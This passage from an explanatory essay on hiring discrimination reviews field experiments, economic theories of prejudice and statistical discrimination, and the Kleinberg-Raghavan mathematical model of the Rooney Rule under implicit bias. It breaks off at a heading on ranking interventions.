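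*The State of Hiring Discrimination*, a meta-analysis by Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert (2023), covers nearly all the correspondence experiments published between 2005 and 2020. Employers treated older, disabled and less attractive applicants at least as badly as ethnic minority applicants. Ethnic discrimination fell in Europe, but there was no other clear trend. By contrast, *On the Trajectory of Discrimination* (Schaerer and colleagues, 2023), which pooled 85 field experiments on sex discrimination from 1976 to 2020, found that the preference for men in male-dominated and mixed occupations had vanished by about 2009 and may have slightly reversed. Discrimination against men in female-dominated occupations had not changed.

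Unequal treatment can also begin before anyone applies. For *What Happens Before?*, Milkman, Akinola and Chugh (2015) emailed 6,548 professors at 259 American universities, posing as prospective doctoral students who wanted to discuss research. The emails differed only in the student's name and in whether the student asked to meet that day or the following week. When the meeting was a week away, professors replied to White men more often than to women and minorities as a group. The estimated gap was 25 percentage points in business and about 8 in the natural and social sciences, but in the fine arts women and minorities received more replies, by about 7 points. The bias was entirely in who got a reply, since professors who did reply were equally willing to help everyone. The gap was no smaller in fields with more women and minorities on the faculty.

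Promotion is harder to test this way because researchers can't place fictitious employees in a company. Benson, Li and Shue (2022), in *"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap*, instead used the records of 29,809 management-track employees at a North American retail chain, where supervisors rated each person's past performance and future potential. Women were 7.4 percent more likely than men to get the top performance rating but 28 percent less likely to get the top potential rating, and they were 13 percent less likely to be promoted. Lower potential ratings accounted for up to half of the promotion gap. Yet women later outperformed men who had received the same ratings, and they were less likely to leave. A column in the *Press Herald* notes that the gap in the chance of promotion was only one or two percentage points a year and suggests it might be random. In a dataset this large, the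 gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and a small yearly gap matters more when there are many levels of promotion. Women were 56 percent of entry-level workers in the stores but 14 percent of district managers.

### The dispute over academic science

Two famous experiments on hiring in science reached opposite conclusions. Moss-Racusin, Dovidio and colleagues (2012), in *Science faculty's subtle gender biases favor male students*, asked 127 professors of biology, chemistry and physics to assess the same application for a job as laboratory manager. Half saw a man's name on it and half saw a woman's. On a seven-point scale, they rated the man's competence at about 4.0 and the woman's at 3.3. They offered the man an average salary of $30,238 and the woman $26,508. Female professors favored the man as male professors did, even though the professors said they liked the woman more.

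Moss-Racusin and colleagues concluded that the bias was probably unintentional, partly because it did not depend on the professor's sex, age or field. This inference is weak because female professors can also hold conscious beliefs about women. The researchers also found that professors with more "subtle bias" rated the female applicant lower. But they measured subtle bias with the Modern Sexism Scale, on which people rate how much they agree with statements, so the experiment provides more evidence about stated views than the term "subtle bias" suggests.

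In *National hiring experiments reveal 2:1 faculty preference for women*, Williams and Ceci (2015) asked professors to choose between equally strong applicants for assistant professorships, and the professors preferred women by two to one. Professors comparing a man with an equally strong woman may choose her to show that they favour diversity, so Williams and Ceci had another 127 professors rate just one applicant each. Women still received higher ratings. WISELI, a centre for women in science at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, has gathered responses from scholars who suspect that the design produced the result. The candidates were also outstanding, whereas the would-be laboratory manager was merely decent, and stereotypes can affect judgments more when a record is middling. In a follow-up, *Women have substantial advantage in STEM faculty hiring*, Ceci and Williams (2015) found that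 the preference for women did not hold when the man had the stronger record.

Honeycutt, Lewis, Careem and colleagues reran the first experiment with the original materials and larger samples in *Are STEM Faculty Biased Against Female Applicants?* *More Evidence of Biases Against Men than Against Women in Faculty Hiring* reports a total of more than 1,100 professors. The original result did not replicate, and the professors slightly favoured the woman. Attitudes may have changed since 2012, so this does not prove that the first result was a fluke, but 127 people was a small sample for a general claim.

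Real hiring records fit this pattern. *Women have substantial advantage in STEM faculty hiring* reports that at 89 research universities, women were 20 percent of applicants and 32 percent of hires in mathematics, and 12 percent of applicants and 20 percent of hires in physics. These figures do not show favouritism by themselves, because the women may have been stronger candidates or more selective about where they applied. Newly hired female computer science professors had applied for an average of 6 posts, compared with 25 for the men. In *Is Academia Biased Against White Men?*, Stewart-Williams (2026) describes a study by Scott Desposato in which female and minority political scientists were more likely to get tenure-track jobs, even after he controlled for publications and the rank of their doctoral programme.

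American universities now seem, on balance, to give women a modest advantage when they hire new professors, but this may depend on the period. In an experiment by Deborah Wu and Nilanjana Dasgupta, summarised in Stewart-Williams's *Reversing Bias Rather Than Eliminating It*, 796 professors rated identical CVs higher under female and Black names. Wu and Dasgupta collected the data in 2020–21 and warn that the pattern may not have outlasted the norms of those years. The advantage also does not extend to teaching evaluations, where the adversarial collaboration described in APS's *Exploring Gender Bias in Six Key Domains of Academic Science* found that students rate female teachers lower although they learn just as much from them.

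### Dislike, beliefs and attention

The economist Gary Becker, in *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), treated prejudice as a taste that employers pay to indulge. An employer with this taste acts as if a worker from the affected group costs

w × (1 + d)

where w is the wage and d is the strength of the dislike. Suppose an applicant would produce $22 of value an hour for a wage of $20. An employer with d = 0.15 behaves as if she cost $23, turns her away and gives up $2 an hour. Prejudiced firms should therefore earn less, and strong competition should squeeze them. The prejudice may also belong to customers, in which case indulging it can pay. Kline and colleagues found smaller racial gaps at more profitable firms and larger gaps in industries where staff deal with the public, as Becker's theory predicts. But profitable firms may simply be better run, and their finding about centralised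 recruiting makes that a serious possibility.

An employer with no dislike of anyone may still discriminate. Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow showed in the early 1970s how this happens when employers know little about each applicant and use a group average to fill in the rest. Economists call it statistical discrimination. If true values within a group follow a bell curve and the employer sees a noisy signal, such as a test score, the best estimate is a weighted average:

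perceived value = λ × signal + (1 − λ) × group average

The weight λ is the variance of true values divided by that variance plus the variance of the noise. A perfect test has λ = 1 and a worthless one has λ = 0. Take two applicants who both score 80, from groups that average 70 and 60, and a test with λ = 0.6. The employer's estimates are

0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 70 = 76

0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 60 = 72

Applicants with equal scores end up with estimates 4 points apart. A better test, with λ = 0.9, would cut the gap to 1 point. The usual defence of the practice is that the estimates are right on average, but they still underrate an applicant from the lower-scoring group who really is worth 80.

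Gaps can arise even when groups have equal average scores. If the test is noisier for one group, employers will discount that group's high scores more, which hurts the group whenever the bar is high. Differences in spread can also cause gaps, even when the evaluation is unbiased. *Greater male variability may help explain persistent gender gaps in hiring* (Dolan, 2026) describes a simulation in which employers who reject most applicants hire more men if men's scores vary more.

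The formula produces the same gap when the employer's averages are false. If both groups actually average 70 but the employer thinks one of them averages 60, he still estimates 76 and 72, and the second estimate is now 4 points too low on average. Bohren, Haggag, Imas and Pope (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, found that fewer than 7 percent of the economics papers they reviewed had considered this possibility. Researchers who assume that employers' beliefs are accurate will attribute to dislike any part of the gap that the true averages can't explain.

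Beliefs about a group can also cause gaps before an evaluator reads any applications. Bartoš, Bauer, Chytilová and Matějka (2016), in *Attention Discrimination*, start from the fact that reading takes effort. Suppose an employer expects 20 percent of applicants from the comparison group and 10 percent from the affected group to be worth hiring. Finding a good applicant is worth 8 units, and reading an application takes effort equivalent to 1 unit. The expected benefit of reading an application is then 1.6 units for the comparison group and 0.8 for the affected group, so the employer reads every application from the comparison group and none from the affected group. A modest difference in beliefs, true or false, thus excludes everyone in the affected group, including applicants with excellent CVs.

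All these accounts concern the evaluator, but candidates may also have unequal records because someone treated them unequally earlier. Bircan, Friebel and Stahl, in *Gender Promotion Gaps in Knowledge Work*, studied more than 10,000 investment projects at a financial institution and found that who got to lead project teams was crucial in explaining why women won fewer promotions early in their careers. Even if a promotion committee rewarded leadership experience fairly, unequal chances to lead would still produce unequal promotions. Similarly, the students whose emails went unanswered could be at a disadvantage when they applied, because they lacked the research experience they had asked for. Correspondence studies can't detect these earlier differences, because the researchers make the candidates' records equal.

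Implicit bias can be part of any of these explanations, because an evaluator may not notice her dislike of a group, her beliefs about it, or how quickly she puts an application down. An experiment that separates dislike from belief therefore does not show whether the evaluator intended to act on either one.

### Telling the explanations apart

Better information about individual applicants should shrink a gap caused by employers' beliefs about a group, but do little to shrink one caused by dislike. In Germany, Kaas and Manger (2012) applied for student internships under German and Turkish names. German names got about 14 percent more callbacks overall, but the difference disappeared among applications that included a reference praising the applicant's personality. Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, studied what happened when employers lost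 information. They sent about 15,000 applications in New Jersey and New York City before and after new rules stopped employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. Among employers that had asked the question, White applicants' lead in callbacks rose from 7 percent to 43 percent. Employers who could no longer see a record seem to have guessed from race, and Agan and Starr think these guesses exaggerated the real difference in conviction rates.

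More information about applicants does not always narrow the gap. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, a better CV raised callbacks substantially for White names and much less for Black ones. Simple statistical discrimination does not readily explain that difference, but it would make sense if employers stopped reading when they reached the name. Bartoš and colleagues tested this directly by recording whether recipients opened an applicant's details. Employers in the Czech Republic and Germany put less effort into inspecting CVs from applicants with minority names, whereas Czech landlords looked harder at minority applicants. Their theory predicts both results. An employer who rejects nearly everyone is looking for someone worth accepting, so he starts with the applicants he expects to be good, while a landlord who would accept most people looks more closely at those he expects to have a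 reason to reject. Dislike alone would not easily produce this reversal.

If discrimination comes from false beliefs, evidence of ability should reduce it. Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg (2019), in *The Dynamics of Discrimination*, posted mathematics questions on an online forum from accounts with male and female names. Women with new accounts got worse evaluations than men, but women whose accounts had a strong record got better ones. Dislike of women would not have produced this reversal. The researchers explain it by proposing that some users underrate women and that others, knowing this, infer that a woman with a strong record must have been better than her ratings indicate.

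The retail chain is more puzzling, because women who had outperformed their potential ratings again got lower ratings for potential the next year. Accurate statistical discrimination cannot explain this, and supervisors should have corrected a simple mistake. Benson and colleagues found signs of another motive. Men were more likely to quit when the firm passed them over, supervisors knew it, and they appeared to give men higher ratings to keep them. In the summary published with their data, Benson, Li and Shue (2025) attribute the gap to both strategic retention and stereotyping. A supervisor who inflates a man's rating to keep him may not undervalue women, even unconsciously, and training the supervisor to notice stereotypes would not remove the incentive.

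The gap in professors' replies appeared when students asked to meet the following week and largely closed when they asked to meet the same day. In Milkman and colleagues' regression, a same-day request lowered White men's reply rate by 5.5 percentage points and raised everyone else's by 2.3, so the gap closed mostly because professors replied to White men less often. Steady dislike would not explain why the gap depended on the date. Implicit bias might, because people may rely more on stereotypes when they think about distant events. But same-day requests are so hard to grant that replies to them may reflect politeness more than willingness to mentor.

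If people discriminate without meaning to, telling them about it might be enough to stop them. American professional basketball provided an unplanned test. Economists had shown that referees called fewer fouls against players of their own race. *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* (Pope, Price and Wolfers, 2018) found that this bias continued until newspapers covered the research in 2007 and then disappeared, although the league said it had not changed the referees' training or incentives. Public attention also gave referees a reason to suppress a conscious preference, so the result is consistent with implicit bias but doesn't prove it.

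Tom Cunningham and Jonathan de Quidt, in *Implicit Preferences Inferred from Choice* (2016), proposed a way to detect implicit preferences from decisions alone, without reaction times. They assume that an implicit preference has more influence when other differences between the options obscure it. Imagine a manager who makes three choices:

| Woman's degree | Man's degree | Manager picks |
| --- | --- | --- |
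| Economics | Economics | The woman |
| Economics | Law | The man |
| Law | Economics | The man |

The degrees cannot explain the last two choices, because the manager picks the man whichever degree he has. Neither dislike of women nor low expectations of them can explain the first choice, where the manager picks the woman. The manager favours women when the candidates differ only in sex, and men when they also differ in something that could justify the choice. Cunningham and de Quidt would infer an explicit preference for women and an implicit one for men.

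Barron, Ditlmann, Gehrig and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2020), in *Explicit and Implicit Belief-Based Gender Discrimination*, used the same logic in a hiring experiment designed to rule out dislike as a motive. Some participants discriminated against women even when their choices plainly revealed it. Others did so only when differences in the candidates' qualifications could disguise it. This is some of the best evidence that discrimination can depend on whether a choice exposes it, and it doesn't rely on the IAT. But people who knowingly hide their prejudice would make the same choices. The method therefore separates open from disguised discrimination without showing whether the people who disguise it are also deceiving themselves.

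Professors in both the single-applicant check and the replication saw one applicant each and still favoured women. This is evidence against reconciling the two experiments on science hiring by supposing that professors favour women in side-by-side comparisons, where their choice is revealing, and men when they see only one applicant.

Several mechanisms can operate in the same firm, and a remedy for one may have no effect on another or make it worse, as the rules on criminal records did. The table lists the evidence that best identifies each mechanism.

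| Mechanism | Telling evidence | Fitting remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dislike (taste) | The gap survives good information about individuals and costs the firm money | Enforcement and competition that make discrimination expensive |
| Accurate statistical discrimination | The gap shrinks as information improves, and people with equal ratings perform equally well | Work samples and other precise tests of the individual |
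| False beliefs | The gap shrinks or reverses when evaluators see evidence of ability | Regular feedback on how past ratings compared with later performance |
| Unequal attention | Evaluators leave more applications from one group unopened, and better CVs help that group less | Hiding names until someone has read the application, or a minimum reading time |
| Retention motive | Ratings rise with the risk that the employee will leave | Separate decisions about keeping people and promoting them |
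| Earlier disadvantage | Evaluators treat equal records equally, but the records differ | Fair access to mentoring and to assignments that lead to promotion |
| Implicit bias | The gap appears when other differences obscure the role of group, and fades when people notice it | Criteria fixed in advance, and checks on the pattern of decisions |

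## How is implicit bias modelled mathematically?

An employer who suspects that a hiring committee undervalues one group can require it to shortlist at least one candidate from that group. This requirement is called the Rooney Rule, after a policy the National Football League adopted in 2002 for hiring head coaches. Supporters think it offsets bias, while critics worry that it puts weaker candidates on the shortlist. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, analysed mathematically whether the rule raises or lowers the expected quality of the people shortlisted. The answer depends on how strong the bias is, how many people from the affected group apply, how long the shortlist is and how much candidates differ in ability.

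### The model

Suppose n candidates from the comparison group apply for a job, along with αn from the affected group, where α is at most 1. With n = 100 and α = 0.3, that means 100 and 30 people. Every candidate's true value comes independently from the same distribution, a power law:

share of candidates worth at least t = 1 / t^(1+δ), for t ≥ 1

The parameter δ > 0 sets how unequal the candidates' values are. With δ = 1, a quarter of candidates have a value of at least 2, one in a hundred has a value of at least 10, and one in ten thousand has a value of at least 100. A smaller δ makes very high values more common.

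The committee sees the true value of comparison-group candidates exactly, but divides everyone else's by the bias factor:

perceived value = true value / β

The committee ranks the candidates by perceived value and takes the top k as finalists. Kleinberg and Raghavan measure the quality of a shortlist by adding up the finalists' true values. The Rooney Rule changes the shortlist only if all k finalists come from the comparison group. The committee must then replace the lowest-ranked finalist with the highest-ranked candidate from the affected group.

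The rule therefore raises expected quality if the newcomer is worth more, on average, than the person she displaces. This average must account for the committee having ranked her lower, because even a biased committee's rejection is some evidence against a candidate.

The same algebra can describe other kinds of bias. Becker's prejudiced employer hires a worker only if her value divided by 1 + d exceeds her wage, where d is the strength of his dislike. He therefore behaves like a committee with β = 1 + d. Kleinberg and Raghavan, however, treat the discount as a mistake and judge the outcome by the finalists' true value. They also assume that committees are unwilling or unable to correct for their bias, so someone else has to constrain the choice.

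### Extreme bias

The easiest case to solve is one in which the committee ranks every comparison-group candidate above every affected-group candidate and picks two finalists. Without the rule, it picks the two best comparison-group candidates. The rule makes it replace the second-best of the n comparison-group candidates with the best of the αn affected-group candidates.

Among m candidates, about m / t^(1+δ) have a value of at least t. This number falls to one when t = m^(1/(1+δ)), so the expected value of the best candidate grows in proportion to m^(1/(1+δ)). Shrinking the pool from n to αn candidates therefore multiplies this expected value by α^(1/(1+δ)).

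For the second-best candidate, write x = δ/(1+δ). In a large pool the best candidate is worth Γ(x) × n^(1/(1+δ)) on average and the second-best Γ(1+x) × n^(1/(1+δ)), where Γ is the gamma function, a continuous version of the factorial. Since Γ(1+x) = x × Γ(x), the second-best is worth δ/(1+δ) times as much as the best. The rule therefore raises expected quality when

α^(1/(1+δ)) > δ/(1+δ), or equivalently α > (δ/(1+δ))^(1+δ)

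With δ = 1, the threshold is 0.5² = 0.25, so α = 0.3 is just high enough for the rule to raise the expected total. The square root of 0.3 is about 0.55, so the total rises from 1.5 to about 1.55 times the expected value of the best comparison-group candidate. In a search with 100 comparison-group and 30 affected-group applicants, the best comparison-group candidate is worth 17.7 on average, the second-best 8.9 and the best affected-group candidate 9.7.

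Yet in any one search, the rule is more likely to make the shortlist worse than better. The newcomer is better than the person she displaces unless the two best of all 130 applicants both come from the comparison group. Each of those two comes from the comparison group with probability about 1/1.3, so both do with probability about 0.59, and the rule improves the shortlist only about 41 percent of the time.

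The average still rises because the gains are larger than the losses. A swap can never cost more than the displaced candidate was worth, but the newcomer might be a star. In this example, a swap that helps adds about 8.8 on average, and one that hurts costs about 4.6:

0.41 × 8.8 − 0.59 × 4.6 ≈ 0.9

An employer who runs hundreds of searches would benefit overall from the rule, but a manager who judged it by the searches she remembered could easily conclude that it was failing.

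However few affected-group candidates there are, the rule helps if δ is small enough. At δ = 0.05, the threshold for α is about 0.04. The rule can help even when the comparison group could be split into two halves, each much larger than the affected group. The best person in each half should then be worth more, on average, than the best affected-group candidate. But one of these two people is the best in the whole comparison group, and the committee shortlists that person with or without the rule. The rule only affects the place that would otherwise go to the worse of the two, and in a power law with a small δ, the runner-up is usually far behind the best.

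The threshold for α rises with δ but never exceeds 1/e, or about 0.37. So for any δ, the rule raises the average quality of an extremely biased committee's two-person shortlist if the affected group's pool is at least 37% as large as the comparison group's.

### Weaker bias

With a finite β, some affected-group candidates reach the shortlist without help. Dividing their values by β has the same effect at the top of the ranking as removing many of them from the pool. With δ = 1 and β = 2, they clear any high bar only a quarter as often, so 40 of them compete as if they were 10. The relative size of the affected group, as it appears to the committee, is

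c = α / β^(1+δ)

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that for a two-person shortlist and a large number of applicants, the rule raises expected quality exactly when

(α^(1−x) / x) × (1+c)^(1+x) × [1 − (c/(1+c))^x × (1 + x/(1+c))] > 1

where x is again δ/(1+δ). The left-hand side is the newcomer's average value divided by that of the person she displaces, in the searches where the rule changes the shortlist. With δ = 1 the condition simplifies to

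2√α × [(1+c)^1.5 − √c × (1.5+c)] > 1

The left-hand side always increases with β, so each combination of α and δ has at most one threshold, above which the rule helps. With δ = 1, the threshold is about 1.85 if the two groups are the same size, 2.9 if α = 0.5 and 8.9 if α = 0.3. A committee with β = 8.9 would treat a candidate worth 10 as if she were worth 1.1. Below α = 0.25, the rule doesn't help however large β is.

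The effect of δ is not monotonic. With α = 0.3 and β = 10, the rule helps at δ = 1 but hurts at δ = 0.5 and at δ = 3. When δ is small, most of the possible gain comes from rare, exceptional candidates, who are so far ahead that the committee picks them even after dividing their value by ten. When δ is large, there are hardly any exceptional candidates, and the best candidate in a small pool tends to be slightly worse than the second-best in a large one.

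A longer shortlist makes the rule more likely to help. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if the rule raises expected quality with k finalists, it also does so with k + 1, provided that k is small relative to the pool. A committee with more places gives up a weaker candidate when it has to reserve one. For α = 0.5, β = 1.58 and δ = 1, their formulas give these results:

| Finalists | Searches in which the rule changes the shortlist | Newcomer's average value relative to the person displaced | Chance that the swap is an improvement |
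| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 69% | 0.78 | 36% |
| 3 | 58% | 0.94 | 49% |
| 4 | 48% | 1.03 | 59% |

For this committee, the rule lowers average quality with two or three finalists and raises it with four. The formulas describe very large pools, but their error is about 1 percent with 50 comparison-group applicants and reasonable values of the other parameters.

### When true value has a ceiling

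A power law puts no limit on a candidate's value, but some jobs limit how much one employee can achieve, and some measures, such as percentile rank, have a maximum. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a result much more favourable to the rule for these cases. If the two groups are the same size and there are two finalists, the rule raises expected quality for any continuous distribution with a ceiling, once enough people apply. The bias can take almost any form, as long as it keeps the perceived value of affected-group candidates at least some fixed distance below the ceiling.

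Suppose that true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that each group has 100 applicants. With β = 1.05, no affected-group candidate can appear worth more than 0.952. At least two comparison-group candidates will nearly always exceed that, so even this slight bias nearly always shuts out the whole affected group. The best affected-group candidate is worth 0.990 on average and the second-best comparison-group candidate 0.980, so the rule helps by only 0.01 on average.

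The result also depends on the groups being the same size. With only 30 applicants from the affected group, the best of them would be worth 0.968 on average, and the rule would lower the quality of the shortlist. When values are evenly spread, the rule improves the shortlist only if the affected group is at least about half the size of the comparison group.

### Estimating β from past hires

If an employer hires the candidate with the highest perceived value in each search, the hire comes from the affected group with a probability of c/(1+c). Past hires can therefore be used to estimate β. If N of m hires came from the affected group, and α was the same each time, the best-fitting value is

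β = ((m/N − 1) × α)^(1/(1+δ))

If a firm has half as many affected-group applicants as comparison-group applicants, 10 of every 30 hires should come from the affected group when there is no bias. If only 5 do, then (30/5 − 1) × 0.5 = 2.5, and β is about 1.58 with δ = 1 or 1.84 with δ = 0.5. Thirty hires are too few for a precise estimate. With δ = 1, a 95 percent interval for β runs from just under 1 to about 2.9, so it includes β = 1, which means no bias.

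The larger problem is that the formula assumes equally able pools, which more data would not fix. If affected-group applicants really were worth less by a factor of 1.58, an unbiased committee would hire the same 5 people. The formula can only estimate the bias multiplied by any real difference between the pools. Affected-group applicants could also be stronger than the others if they are choosier about where they apply, as women in computer science may be, and the estimate of β would then be too low. An employer cannot cite an estimate made this way from hiring records as proof that the pools are equal, because the formula already assumes they are.

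Correspondence studies avoid this problem by using matched applications. In the model, if an employer calls back everyone above a fixed bar, the comparison group's callback rate is β^(1+δ) times the affected group's. With δ = 1, the 50 percent advantage for White-sounding names in Boston and Chicago corresponds to a β of about 1.22, and the 9 percent advantage at large American companies to about 1.04. These conversions are rough because fictitious applicants with similar CVs are not draws from a power law. Still, both figures are far below the 1.85 that would justify the rule for a two-person shortlist with equal pools. At β = 1.22, the rule would raise average quality only on shortlists of six or more, and at six it would change fewer than one shortlist in twenty. The case for the rule is stronger at the companies that discriminate most, where the callback gaps are much larger than average.

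### Stronger bias, weaker hires

A department that sets a higher bar for one group does not always hire better people from that group, as a simple example from Kleinberg and Raghavan shows. Two departments each interview one candidate from each group every year, and each candidate is equally likely to be worth 1, 5, 9 or 13. Department A hires the affected-group candidate only if she is more than twice as good as the other candidate. Department B requires her to be more than three times as good.

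Department A hires her when she is worth 5, 9 or 13 and her rival is worth 1, or when she is worth 13 and her rival is worth 5. Her average value in those four cases is 10. Department B hires her only in the first three cases, because 13 is not more than three times 5, so the average falls to 9. The tougher standard rejects her when she is worth 13 and faces a decent rival, but still accepts her when she is worth 5 and faces a poor one. A department that hired her whenever she was better than her rival would get an average of 10.3.

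This example weakens a common test for bias, which checks whether the people hired from one group outperform everyone else. The reversal does not occur with power laws, but an investigator rarely knows the distribution. Comparing people who received the same rating is safer, because in the model an affected-group candidate is worth β times as much as a rival from the other group with the same perceived value, whatever the distribution. Researchers made this kind of comparison at the retail chain, where women outperformed men with equal ratings for potential.

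### Is the discount constant?

Kleinberg and Raghavan base the constant divisor largely on *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (Wennerås and Wold, 1997), which studied 114 applicants for 20 postdoctoral fellowships at the Swedish Medical Research Council in 1995. Sixteen men and four women won fellowships. The council at first refused to release the reviewers' scores, but a court ruled that they were official documents.

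Wennerås and Wold measured productivity in impact points, with one point for a paper in a journal whose articles receive one citation a year on average. In their main regression, each point added 0.0033 to an applicant's competence score, which ran from 0 to 4, and being male added 0.21. A woman therefore needed about 0.21 / 0.0033 = 64 more points than a man to get the same score, with a margin of error from 35 to 93. The average applicant had 40 points, so a woman had to be (40 + 64) / 40 = 2.6 times as productive as a man with 40 points to match his score. A personal tie to a committee member raised the score by almost exactly as much as being male.

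That figure corresponds to a β of 2.6 only at average productivity. Under the same regression, a woman would need 4.2 times the productivity of a man with 20 points and 1.6 times that of a man with 100. Wennerås and Wold assumed a fixed bonus for men, so their regression could not have shown a constant ratio. β also depends on what counts as value. If value is the competence score, a man with 40 points gets about 2.43 and an equally productive woman 2.22, a ratio of only 1.1.

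Whether bias is modelled as subtracting a fixed amount from a candidate's value or dividing it by a fixed factor matters a great deal in a power-law model. The best candidates in a large pool have enormous values, so subtracting a fixed amount hardly affects their ranking, while dividing by a fixed factor affects it just as much however large the values are. With a fixed subtraction, a committee choosing from a large pool would select almost as if it were unbiased, and forcing it to replace a finalist would lower average quality.

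Some later evidence suggests that the discount grows with merit. *Positive bias for European men in peer reviewed applications for faculty position* (Holst and Hägg, 2017) found that reviewers' scores at the Karolinska Institute, a Swedish medical university, rose with productivity for men but not for women. A divisor would make women's scores rise more slowly with productivity, but it would not remove the relationship. *Gender Bias Impacts Top-Merited Candidates*, which covers recruitment grants at the same university from 2014 to 2017, found the bias among the strongest applicants. That fits a divisor better than a fixed subtraction, but both studies come from one institution.

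A β of 2.6 is a poor guide to grant review in general. *Gender differences in grant peer review*, a meta-analysis of 21 studies, found that men's odds of getting a grant were only about 7 percent higher than women's. This gap does not measure bias directly, because it does not account for differences in the applications, but a bias as strong as the Swedish one would probably produce a larger gap if it were common.

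Hensvik and Nilsson (2025), in *Equality for Granted*, report that after the public disclosure in Sweden, the council phased out all-male committees, reviewers changed how they made decisions and the average bias in favour of men disappeared. This contradicts the assumption that committees cannot correct themselves, at least under public scrutiny, but it supports the model's claim that bias lowers the quality of the people an institution selects. Where committees had been biased, the long-run research output of grant winners rose by 27 percent of a standard deviation, relative to that of winners chosen by committees that had not been biased. Some later models drop the fixed discount. In *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias in the Long Term* (2020), for example, a panel revises its bias after seeing how good its choices were.

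New York's selective public high schools provide a much larger dataset. Faenza, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing the Filtering Effect in Public School Admissions*, found that disadvantaged students' test scores closely matched everyone else's when multiplied by about 1.13. Adding 49 points to each score also produced a close match, so even these data do not show whether the gap is a ratio or a fixed amount. The schools admit students on test scores alone, so no evaluator is undervaluing anyone because of their group. The researchers assume that both groups have the same innate ability and interpret the gap as unequal opportunity to prepare. The same β can therefore represent either an evaluator's bias or unequal preparation that a test measures fairly, and these need quite different remedies.

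### How unequal are candidates?

The case for a power law is that a few people account for much of the output in science, entertainment and business. Kleinberg and Raghavan give lifetime citations and artists' sales as examples and cite *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007), but that paper's support is more qualified than the model needs. Its estimates imply a δ of 1.16 for citations per scientific paper, 1.7 for sales of bestselling books and 2.3 for the number of papers a mathematician writes. The citation estimate describes individual papers, not careers, and the power law applies only to papers with at least about 160 citations, fewer than 1 percent of the total. A log-normal distribution, which has a somewhat thinner tail, is also plausible in all three cases.

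In 2012 the organisational psychologists O'Boyle and Aguinis examined 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and concluded that individual performance follows a power law instead of a bell curve. Aguinis later revised that conclusion with Joo and Bradley in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, which compared seven distributions across 229 samples, including bank tellers and grocery checkers. In about 75 percent of the samples, a distribution with an exponential tail was probably the best fit. Such a distribution produces fewer extreme performers than a power law.

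If candidates' values follow an exponential distribution, the best candidate in a large pool beats the second-best by one unit on average, where a unit is the average value of a candidate. Shrinking the pool from n to αn lowers the expected value of its best candidate by ln(1/α) units. Under extreme bias, the rule helps only if this loss is less than 1 unit, so α has to exceed 0.37. At α = 0.3 the loss is 1.2 units and the rule doesn't help, although it does under a power law with δ = 1. The power law, which supports the rule for smaller groups, is probably the wrong model for ordinary jobs.

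The harm done by a given β also depends on the shape of the distribution. Faenza and colleagues fitted a power law to the adjusted scores of students who qualified for New York's selective schools and got an exponent of 8.9, or δ = 7.9. These students' scores are close together, so a multiplier of 0.88 means that disadvantaged students clear a high bar about a third as often as equally able students from the other group. With δ = 1, the same multiplier would reduce their rate by less than a quarter.

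### What counts as quality?

Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that both groups have the same distribution of true values, partly because they think real differences are often small compared with the effects of bias, and partly because equal distributions are the natural case to solve first. But small differences matter near a threshold. In the extreme-bias example with α = 0.3 and δ = 1, the rule stops helping if affected-group applicants are worth 10 percent less on average, and helps by a much wider margin if they are worth 10 percent more. A firm will rarely know how its applicant pools differ that precisely.

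The committee in the model also judges comparison-group candidates perfectly, which no real committee does, and random errors in judgement can change the results even when the average discount stays the same. The model reduces merit to one number. Kleinberg and Raghavan acknowledge that a measure such as lifetime citations is imperfect. Such a measure can also reflect earlier discrimination, as the French cashiers' scanning speeds did.

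The measure of success is easier to question. Adding up the finalists' true values makes sense if the employer hires all of them, but most searches end with one hire. Kleinberg and Raghavan stop at the shortlist and do not model the interviews. If the interviews are accurate and the firm hires the best finalist, the rule never lowers the value of the person hired in this model, because it never removes the best finalist. With extreme bias, α = 0.3 and δ = 1, it would raise the expected value of the person hired by about 14 percent. If the interviewers share the committee's bias, however, they will again rank the candidate added by the rule last, and the rule will not change who gets the job.

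## Can shortlist rules correct a biased ranking?

The Rooney Rule reserves one place on a shortlist. Many employers start from a ranking instead, and a recruiter who reads the top of a long list carefully may never reach the bottom. Bias can then harm candidates just by moving them down the list. Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2020), in *Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, extended Kleinberg and Raghavan's model to rankings, with the same discount β, and looked for rules that would undo this harm.

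### The value of a ranking

Each position gets a weight, which is smaller further down the list because candidates there receive less attention:

value of a ranking = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + vₙwₙ

Here w₁ is the true value of the person ranked first and v₁ is the weight of first place. A common choice is vⱼ = 1/log₂(j + 1), which gives the first four places weights of 1, 0.63, 0.5 and 0.43. If every weight is 1, the order doesn't matter and the problem is again to choose a shortlist.

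Suppose two comparison-group candidates are worth 10 and 7, and two affected-group candidates are worth 9 and 6. With β = 2, the evaluator sees the second pair as 4.5 and 3, so she ranks the four in the order 10, 7, 9, 6. Her ranking is worth 21.5, while the correct one (10, 9, 7, 6) is worth 21.8. Requiring at least one affected-group candidate in the top two would restore the correct order. Requiring two in the top four would change nothing, because the top four already includes everyone. A representation constraint therefore sets a minimum number of affected-group candidates for the top one, the top two, the top three and so on.

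Celis and colleagues prove that for any set of candidates, some set of minimums leads the evaluator to a ranking as valuable as the best one, however large β is. For each k, the minimum for the top k places is the number of affected-group candidates in the top k of the correct ranking. The evaluator's bias lowers these candidates in her ranking, so she never puts more of them in the top k than the minimum requires. But she divides all their values by the same number, so she still orders them correctly among themselves, and each place goes to the right candidate.

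The proof depends on that last step. The Karolinska reviewers' scores for women did not track productivity, so a quota could have made them choose more women but would not have helped them identify the most productive women.

Setting the minimums is also a practical problem, because they come from the correct ranking, and anyone who knew that ranking could choose the shortlist from it without a rule.

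### Proportional shares

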